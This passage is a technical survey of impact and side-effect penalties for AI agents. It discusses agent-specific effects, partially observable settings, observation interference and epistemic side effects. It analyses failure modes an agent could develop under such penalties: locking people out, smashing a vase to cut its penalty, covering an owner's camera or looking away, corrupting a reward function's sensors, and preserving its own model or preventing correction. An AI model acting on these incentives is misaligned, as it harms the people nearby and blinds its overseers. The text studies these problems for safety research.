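*Clinginess* is an agent's tendency to restrain others because it expects to be penalized for what they do. The SafeLife agents that destroyed spawners, which are random generators, behaved this way, and an agent can have the same incentive to restrain people.

An inaction baseline doesn't fully prevent this, because people also react to the agent. Suppose the agent moves a vase from a shelf to a table while cleaning, and visitors then break it 30% of the time instead of 10%. If the penalty is the difference between the probability of breakage and what it would have been had the agent done nothing from the start of the episode, the agent's penalty is 0.2. If the agent also locks the visitors out, the vase never breaks and the penalty falls to 0.1, or to 0 if only losses count. Almost any useful task changes what people do next, so this incentive to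 restrict them would be common.

A designer could instead imagine that the agent does nothing while people behave as they would in response to its actual plan. Their reactions then occur in both the real and imagined worlds, so they cancel out when the two are compared. This fails when a reaction is possible only because of something the agent did. In the imagined world the vase is still on the shelf, so a visitor who bumps into the table doesn't break it, and the agent is still blamed for the vase that breaks in the real world.

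With the stepwise baseline, the default includes whatever visitors do to the vase once it is on the table, so the agent has no reason to lock anyone out. But without inaction rollouts, the agent could avoid penalties by getting people to do damage for it. Rollouts add a penalty of 0.2 when the agent moves the vase, if it can predict how visitors will react. As with the open door, the agent then has no reason to put the vase back.

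Penalizing an agent for people's reactions might not always lead it to restrain those people. Locking people up is also a large change, so a broad enough deviation measure would penalize it, and the agent might avoid influencing people instead. This holds only if the measure counts the loss of everything the people would otherwise have done. A measure that records only the condition of the vase would count locking out the visitors as an improvement or, at worst, as a deviation of 0.1.

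### Measuring the effect through other agents

Instead of including or excluding people's reactions, one can measure how much of an effect passes through them. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, do this by comparing three imagined worlds:

- In the *altered world*, the agent takes some new action and everyone responds.
- In the *reference world*, the agent takes its original action.
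- In the *mixed world*, the agent takes its original action, but a chosen group of other agents act as they would in the altered world. Everyone else acts as in the reference world.

The *agent-specific effect* is the probability of an outcome in the mixed world minus its probability in the reference world. In Startle, the agent stands still in the mixed world, but the visitor behaves as if startled. The vase always breaks in the mixed world and breaks 10% of the time in the reference world, so the effect through the visitor is 0.9, which is the whole effect.

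The mixed world matters when agents interact repeatedly. Triantafyllou and colleagues consider an AI that recommends treatments for sepsis and a clinician who can override it. Suppose the clinician ignores the recommendations and takes over whenever the patient is in critical condition. The AI's first treatment can still affect the clinician's later actions by changing the patient's condition. A path-specific effect that blocks the treatment's influence on the patient is always zero, so it doesn't capture this influence on the clinician. One that allows the treatment to influence the patient can be positive even if the clinician never overrides the AI. The agent-specific effect avoids both errors by taking the clinician's actions from a world where the patient received the new treatment and the outcome from a world where the patient did not.

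Data alone cannot identify the effect if the outcome comes more than one step after the action. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that the effect can be computed for a recorded run under an assumption called noise monotonicity, which fixes an order for each variable's values. They checked how much this assumption matters in a game where six simulated agents move through a network and try to spread out evenly. In 500 failed runs, they found 854 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 75 percentage points. Small errors in the agents' estimated policies did little harm to the estimates of the effect, but assuming the wrong order could make them much worse.

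In their simulation of sepsis, 9,197 alternative actions would each have raised a failed patient's chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. When trust in the AI was fairly high (0.6), close to 40% of the AI's actions in this group had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician alone. The average effect through the clinician fell as trust rose and reached zero when the clinician never overrode the AI, as it should, but the path-specific measure remained positive. These results don't show how common such effects are in general, because the test included only failed runs and actions with large total effects. Another limitation is that the clinician was a program with a fixed policy.

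### Dividing up a counterfactual effect

In their paper on decomposition, Triantafyllou and colleagues split the whole effect of an action into a part that runs through later decisions and a part that runs through the environment. Their formula is

total effect = effect through all agents − reverse effect through states

The effect through all agents is the agent-specific effect when the chosen group includes every agent. The reverse effect is the change in the outcome from undoing the new action in the altered world while keeping every agent's later decisions as they were in that world.

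For the sepsis patient whose ventilation failed, overriding the AI would have given an 82% chance of success. If the patient had still received the original treatment, but the clinician and the AI had afterwards acted as they would have after the override, the chance would have been 37.4%. The remaining 44.6 percentage points come from the new treatment's effect on the patient's condition. Switching from the new treatment back to the original, with the clinician and the AI still acting as they would have after the override, therefore has an effect of −0.446, and subtracting this from 0.374 gives the total of 0.82. One can't get the total by adding the effect through the agents to the effect of the new treatment with all later decisions left as recorded, because a treatment may work only if later decisions fit it.

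Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the 37.4 points between the clinician and the AI using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory. It adds the agents to the group one at a time, records how much each one changes the effect, and averages over every possible order. The resulting shares always add up to the joint effect, whereas separate agent-specific effects need not. In a larger test with 8,728 actions, the discrepancy between the sum of those separate effects and the joint effect reached 95%.

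The paper suggests using the shares to assign blame. If the clinician could not have predicted how the AI would respond, the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame for not overriding it. The other 26.5%, about 22 of the 82 points, runs through the AI's later recommendations. All these figures depend on the assumptions of noise monotonicity and independent noise.

Their gridworld test shows why such shares would be risky in an impact penalty. A language model acts as a planner and tells two other programs which objects to collect and where to deliver them. In the recorded run, the second program collected a pink object. The researchers imagined that it had collected a green one instead, which would have led the planner to send it to a different destination. The Shapley method assigned the whole effect through agents to the program that carried the object, and nothing to the planner, because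 the planner can't change the environment directly. An AI that acts only by giving instructions would also get a share of zero, however much damage people did by following them.

### Whether a person's choice counts as the agent's side effect

One answer is that an effect should count even when it runs through a person's reaction. The agent's action changed what happened, and the vase is broken whether or not a person was involved. Startle breaks nine more vases in every ten rooms than doing nothing, and an exemption for people's reactions would allow all of that damage. A capable agent can often predict how people will respond, so the exemption would become more useful to the agent as it improved. The agent doesn't need to be certain how any one person will react, because it can rely on the change in probabilities.

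The opposite answer is that people are responsible for their own decisions. If an agent truthfully tells the owner that a vase is a cheap copy, and the owner throws it away, most people would not say that the agent destroyed it. Penalizing the agent for the loss would give it a reason to withhold the information or stop the owner from acting on it. Carey makes a similar point about recommender systems, whose users may discover new interests and welcome them, as long as the system did not manipulate them.

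Both answers are right about their own examples, but a causal diagram doesn't distinguish the examples, because a threat, a lie and honest advice all have the form action → person → vase. Effect size doesn't distinguish them either, because good advice can change a person's decision as reliably as a threat.

Part of the problem can be solved without this distinction. If the designer evaluates the task reward as if people behaved as they would by default, the agent gains nothing by startling a visitor to get the room to itself. With a penalty that covers only direct damage, the agent then has no reason to use people or restrain them, but it also has no reason to be careful around them. An agent whose drilling happens to startle visitors would receive no penalty for the vases they drop. To penalize such effects without discouraging honest advice, the designer has to make a value judgement about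 which kinds of influence are acceptable.

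## What partial observation changes

To penalize an agent for interfering with a visitor, someone has to know or estimate what the visitor would have done. In most of the formal work described so far, the agent sees the complete state of its environment. Real agents see only what their sensors detect, and their overseers may see even less.

### Hidden states and beliefs

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the state is hidden. After each action a, the agent receives an observation o, whose probability P(o | s, a) depends on the state s that the environment has reached. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, apply techniques from operations research to choosing actions in such environments. The agent can't base its choices on a state it can't see, so it uses a *belief state* b,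 which gives the probability of each state in light of everything the agent has observed and done. After each step, Bayes' rule updates the belief:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum predicts the next state from the old belief. The first factor gives more weight to states that fit the new observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Hiding the state does not change the definition of interference, because the counterfactual baseline, Fₜ(π′, u), depends only on the baseline policy and the noise. If u also includes the sensor noise, an agent that follows the baseline policy makes the same observations as the reference agent and reaches the same states. The proof that no policy beats the baseline policy on any seed therefore still works. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026)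 points out that an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it when the goal refers to hidden states. Similarly, an agent can interfere without knowing it.

Whether the agent can compute the baseline is a separate question, and so is whether an overseer can check the result. A simulator can compute the penalty exactly because it has access to the hidden state. But if the agent observes its reward, as it does in Buesing and colleagues' setup, the penalty can reveal that state. Suppose such an agent stops the visitor and then receives a mismatch penalty of 1. It then knows that this visitor would have broken the vase, and it can avoid further penalties by breaking the vase itself. Withholding the penalty until the end of the episode would prevent this.

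### What guarding the vase hides

Suppose the agent can see the vase but can't tell a clumsy visitor from a careful one. If it does nothing, it finds out which kind of visitor this was, but if it stops the visitor, its estimate of the chance that the visitor was clumsy stays at 10%. The table shows how this affects the penalty for differing from what would have happened in the same run if the agent had done nothing.

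| What happened | Chance that this visitor would have broken the vase | Estimated penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, vase survives | 0 | 0 |
| Do nothing, vase breaks | 1 | 0 |
| Guard | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Swap, agent leaves the vase intact | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Swap, agent breaks the vase | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The true penalty for Guard is 1 in a tenth of runs and 0 in the rest. The agent can only use the average of 0.1, which was already available before the visitor arrived. Abduction, one of the three steps for answering a counterfactual question, contributes nothing here because the agent has prevented the event that would have provided the evidence.

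The estimates average 0.10 for Guard and 0.18 for Swap, the same as when the penalty used the true noise. An agent that can't see what kind of visitor it is dealing with therefore has the same incentives under either calculation.

Partial observation makes checking harder. An overseer with a complete record of what the agent saw and did can recompute the estimate of 0.1, but can't find out whether that estimate was right about any particular visitor. An overseer who sees only the vase can't even tell doing nothing from Swap.

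A clue can improve the estimate. Suppose that 60% of the visitors who would break the vase stumble in the doorway, and that 10% of the others do too. The probability of a stumble is then 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15, and Bayes' rule gives

P(would break the vase | stumble) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.4

For a visitor who doesn't stumble, the probability falls to 0.04 / 0.85, or about 0.05.

These estimates affect what an agent with a task will do. If stopping a visitor is worth 0.2β in task reward, an agent with the mismatch penalty stops the visitors who walk in steadily and lets in the ones who stumble. This is bad for the vase, but it follows from penalizing the agent for preventing accidents it would not have caused.

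If a visitor stumbles twice, and the stumbles are independent given the kind of visitor, the probability rises to 0.8. Suppose the agent has stopped this visitor because of its task. The expected penalty is now 0.8 for leaving the vase whole and 0.2 for smashing it, so the agent smashes it. Again, counting only losses removes this incentive.

### Penalties that reward looking away

The penalties in the table are averages of the true penalty, weighted by the agent's belief, so they are linear in the belief. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026) explains that ordinary POMDPs allow only rewards of this kind, while a more general model allows any function of the belief. Designers can use nonlinear functions to make an agent seek or avoid uncertainty.

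An impact penalty can have this effect by accident. Total variation distance is not linear in the probabilities, so it depends on how much the agent knows. Suppose the agent compares the chance of breakage under Swap with the chance under inaction, given what it has seen of the visitor so far. If the visitor stumbles, the chance is 0.1 under Swap and 0.4 under inaction. If not, it is 0.1 under Swap and about 0.047 under inaction. The average difference is 0.15 × 0.3 + 0.85 × 0.053 = 0.09.

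| What the agent knows before acting | Swap, comparing distributions | Swap, same run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about this visitor | 0 | 0.18 |
| Whether the visitor stumbled | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Whether the visitor will break the vase | 0.18 | 0.18 |

An agent that compares distributions can therefore use Swap without a penalty if it doesn't watch the doorway. Under interventionist harm, the agent had a similar reason to leave a camera off.

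The general explanation is that a distance between distributions is a convex function, f. When beliefs are calibrated, meaning that events to which the agent gives a 40% chance happen 40% of the time, the beliefs the agent might have after looking average out to its present belief. Jensen's inequality then gives

E[f(belief after looking)] ≥ f(belief before looking)

so looking can raise the expected penalty but never lower it, unless the agent uses what it sees to choose a different action.

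Even an idle agent can have a reason to avoid looking at the vase. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the agent's current belief about the vase and the original 10% risk. If the agent looks after the visit, its belief becomes 0 or 1 and the average penalty is 0.18. If it turns its camera to the wall, its belief stays at 10% and it gets no penalty, but it would also fail to notice damage that it could repair.

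### Penalties that reward bad predictions

The same-run penalty removes the incentive to look away only if the agent's beliefs are calibrated, and learned models are often wrong in unfamiliar situations. Suppose an agent can do its task in ten ways, each with a true penalty of 0.2. It independently estimates each penalty as either 0.1 or 0.3, with equal probability. The estimates are right on average, but the agent chooses the option with the lowest estimate. At least one of the ten estimates is 0.1 in 99.9% of cases, so the agent nearly always expects half the true penalty. A penalty based on the agent's predictions therefore favours actions whose effects the agent underestimates.

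Armstrong and Levinstein think poor prediction helps because it keeps inadvertent effects out of the penalty, but it also keeps out effects that a better model would have predicted.

Basing rewards on an agent's beliefs could prevent some of what *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) calls *input tampering*. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. A reward based on the car's beliefs could avoid this problem, because an accurate model of the world would still place the car on the road.

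But the meaning of a belief state depends on the model that produces it. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the model changes and the reward function doesn't, the reward function may start to encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that anticipates this may try to preserve its current model, even when further training would improve it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* proposes making the agent plan as if it would always use its current model, which removes any incentive to influence later models. This assumes that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The reward function must also decode the beliefs correctly.

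The paper adds that, for ordinary tasks, a designer can reward the agent only when its observations make clear that it has finished, which gives it a reason to gather evidence. The equivalent for an impact penalty would be to assume the worst until the evidence shows otherwise. But after the agent has stopped a visitor, later observations may never reveal what the visitor would have done. The agent would then get the full mismatch penalty of 1 for every visitor it stopped, ten times the true average.

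### Scoring with an outside model

A designer can instead calculate the penalty with a fixed model that the agent cannot change. The scoring functions in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* could come from such a model. If the model also has its own sensors, the agent can't lower its penalty by looking away or by changing its own beliefs.

The agent can still look for actions whose effects the outside model underestimates. This is easier if the agent has information the model lacks. Suppose the agent's task is to keep the vase whole, and only the agent can see who stumbles. Each visitor who stumbles has a 40% chance of breaking the vase, so the agent gains most by stopping those visitors. The outside model gives every visitor a 10% chance, so the mismatch penalty for stopping one who stumbles is only a quarter of what it should be.

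Giving the reward function its own sensors, separate from the agent's, brings back the problem of input tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* notes that when the agent and the reward function share observations, the agent has some reason to keep them accurate because it needs them to plan. With separate observations, the agent can corrupt the reward function's observations without losing any information itself.

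An outside model can also make inactivity too attractive if the penalty depends on how well the model predicts the agent. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) considers a maze in which an agent does well when an observer can predict its next action. The agent might stay in one place, repeating the action the observer expects, so the task needs a small additional penalty to ensure that the agent reaches its goal.

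### Interfering with what people see

An agent can also affect what an overseer can check. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI assistant and a human who share a reward function that only the human knows. Each sees only part of the world.

They call an action *observation-interfering* if another action would have the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but give the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the state could produce the second from the first, for example by adding noise or deleting part of it, but could not produce the first from the second.

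If the owner of the vase is watching through a camera, covering the camera while stopping a visitor is observation-interfering, because the agent could have stopped the visitor without covering it. Stopping the visitor with the camera uncovered is not observation-interfering, even though it prevents the owner from learning whether this visitor was clumsy, because no other action has the same effect on the room and reveals more.

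In one of the paper's examples, an assistant that shares the human's goals does not interfere in this way. The assistant tries to install a piece of software, which works half of the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the human should not run the experiment and gets 0. With a log, the human runs it only when the installation has worked and gets 0.5 on average, so the best assistant turns on logging and reveals its errors.

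Emmons and colleagues prove that an optimal assistant sometimes has to take observation-interfering actions. In their main example, a human asks a computer for a list of the available versions of a program and picks one to install. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the rest of the system, and it can influence the choice only by removing entries from the list. The best policy is to remove the incompatible versions, which makes the list less informative but ensures that every remaining version will work.

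Emmons and colleagues resolve this apparent paradox with a second definition, which compares whole policies and assumes that the human knows which policy the assistant follows. A human who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. They prove that, under this definition, there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference. Oddly, if an assistant knows that a door is locked, not trying the handle in front of the human can count as interference, because trying it would have shown the human that the door was locked.

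The assistant also doesn't need to take observation-interfering actions if it knows nothing that the human doesn't, or if it can tell the human everything without any drawback. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that talking takes time and that people and AI systems may misunderstand each other.

These results assume that the human responds optimally. Otherwise, the assistant can have other reasons to interfere:

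- *Learning preferences.* A human has to choose between two similar computers, and the assistant wants to know how the human would choose between two different types. It can find out by making one of the computers look like the other type. If the human always picks the option with the best immediate result, the assistant may have to do this even if it can send messages. It doesn't need to if the human can also communicate preferences.
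- *Preventing mistakes.* A human chooses between two settings, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7. A full manual reveals the exact values, while a summary reveals only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. The human then gets 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, because someone who learns that the better setting is worth only 1 chooses the wrong one 27% of the time.

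They also simulated a human choosing among five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers. The human saw one number for every product, and the assistant saw the other number for some of them. The assistant could influence the choice only by hiding products. When it had no private information, each additional hidden product lowered the average result. The more the assistant knew, the more products it was best to hide, up to a point. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which made the choice for the human. The simulation illustrates the trade-off but involved no real people.

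Interference makes a human who knows the assistant's policy more uncertain, but they can still form calibrated beliefs, which is why Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception". Few users of an AI system know its policy that well.

Neither definition needs a baseline policy, because each compares the assistant's behaviour with an alternative that has the same effects. Both apply to random environments, where "the same effect" means the same probabilities. So if the state records only the vase, a single-step version of Swap counts as having the same effect as doing nothing. The definitions also don't take into account what the human already knows, so hiding a fact a second time can count as interference even if the human remembers it.

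### Side effects on beliefs

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) broadens the idea of a side effect to include *epistemic side effects*, which are changes to what someone knows or believes that the agent's objective did not specify. If a robot secretly eats the cake in the fridge, its owner still believes there is cake for dinner, but that belief is now false. A robot can also cause ignorance by moving things to unknown places. Even a true belief can do harm, for example if an assistant correctly tells its user that a shopping mall is open and the user catches a disease there.

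Klassen and colleagues extend their earlier method, which rewards a robot for the returns that others can expect after it has finished. The robot sees everything, but the human sees only part of the room. At the end of its task, the robot receives an extra reward proportional to

E[V(h, s)]

where V(h, s) is the return the human can expect if the true state is s and the human has observed h. The average covers the robot's uncertainty about what the human wants and will do. The formula needs both h and s because people act on what they have seen, while the results depend on how things really are.

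This was tested in a simulated kitchen where a robot cooks a meal and a human comes in afterwards. The table gives the human's additional loss under three kinds of reward.

| Situation | Task reward only | Assuming the human sees everything | Using what the human sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human looks for dishes | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| Human looks for utensils | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Human looks for dishes in only one cupboard | Never finds them | 0 | 0 |
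| Wet floor with a warning sign | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Spoiled food in an open cupboard | −8 | −8 | 0 |

With the third reward, the robot puts everything back where the human expects it, which takes four extra steps. It also walks around the warning sign instead of knocking it over, and closes the cupboard. These results depend on the possible human policies, which Klassen and colleagues wrote by hand. A real robot would have to learn how people form beliefs, which is much harder.

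Actions in the kitchen are deterministic, so the experiments don't test random events. The formula averages over random outcomes and needs no baseline, but it rewards the robot for preventing accidents as well as for not causing them. Capping the reward at its value in the starting state, as the same researchers did in earlier work, adds a baseline but doesn't remove the incentive to prevent accidents.

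The method also counts a false belief only if it lowers the human's return. Klassen and colleagues note that one might want to penalize false beliefs directly, but that keeping beliefs stable may be undesirable in a changing world. An agent penalized whenever the owner's beliefs changed would have a reason to hide a vase that a visitor had broken.

A better baseline is what the owner would have believed in the same run if the agent had done nothing. Suppose the owner initially gives each visitor a 10% chance of being clumsy and later sees the vase. If the agent does nothing, the owner learns whether the visitor was clumsy. Under Guard, the owner knows that the agent stopped the visitor, so the estimate stays at 10%. Its average distance from the baseline is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Under Swap, the owner doesn't know what the agent did and blames the visitor whenever the vase is broken.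 The owner is wrong in 18% of runs, so the average distance is also 0.18.

This penalty accounts for the evidence that Guard destroys, but it penalizes ignorance and false belief equally. Squaring the distance distinguishes them, giving 0.09 for Guard and 0.18 for Swap. The designer would still need a good model of the owner's beliefs, which nobody can observe directly.

### A reward revealed late

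The game in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* is also a POMDP. The agent sees the whole state of the world but doesn't know what people want until the designer reveals the true reward function some time later. Before then, it knows only how likely each possible reward function is. The paper compares the agent to a taxi driver without a passenger, who does well to wait somewhere convenient for many likely trips. On this view, a side effect is a loss of value under the reward that the agent doesn't yet know.

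If the designer reveals the reward with a fixed probability p at each step, this problem reduces to an ordinary MDP with the reward

R′(s) = (1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V_R(s)]

and the discount factor (1 − p)γ. Here R is a possible reward function, V_R(s) is the most the agent could earn from state s if R were the true one, and the averages run over all the possibilities. The first term covers the present and the second the ability to do well later. This simplifies the calculation considerably, because efficient methods exist for MDPs but not for POMDPs in general.

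The paper tested whether this criterion agrees with ordinary judgements about side effects. It compared an agent trained with attainable utility preservation to one trained only on its task, with the true reward revealed after ten steps. The attainable-utility agent scored higher for 780 of 1,000 random reward functions in a world where it could push a crate irretrievably into a corner, but for only 493 in a world where it could bump into a pacing human. The paper does not explain the difference.

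The attainable-utility agent led by 472 and 495 points in the two worlds when the reward favored reaching the goal and penalized the side effect, and it trailed by only 2 and 20 under the opposite reward. The criterion therefore captures damage in these worlds, but the second random test suggests that avoiding an intuitive side effect doesn't always preserve much ability to pursue arbitrary goals.

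The theorems allow random transitions and need no baseline. Without one, they don't separate the agent's effects from anyone else's, so the agent still has a reason to guard the vase. The paper also warns that an agent seeking to preserve its own abilities might prevent people from correcting it. The model rules out one way of doing this by assuming that the agent's actions don't affect when the designer reveals the reward.

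If the world were also partly hidden, the agent's later value would depend on what it knew. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a robot that clears a table by throwing things over its shoulder and loses track of where they land. A reward for staying able to do later tasks would discourage this, because the robot might need those things again. Such a reward gives an agent a reason to keep its camera on, but also to watch people more closely than they might like. A penalty on the distance between beliefs instead gives it a reason to look away.
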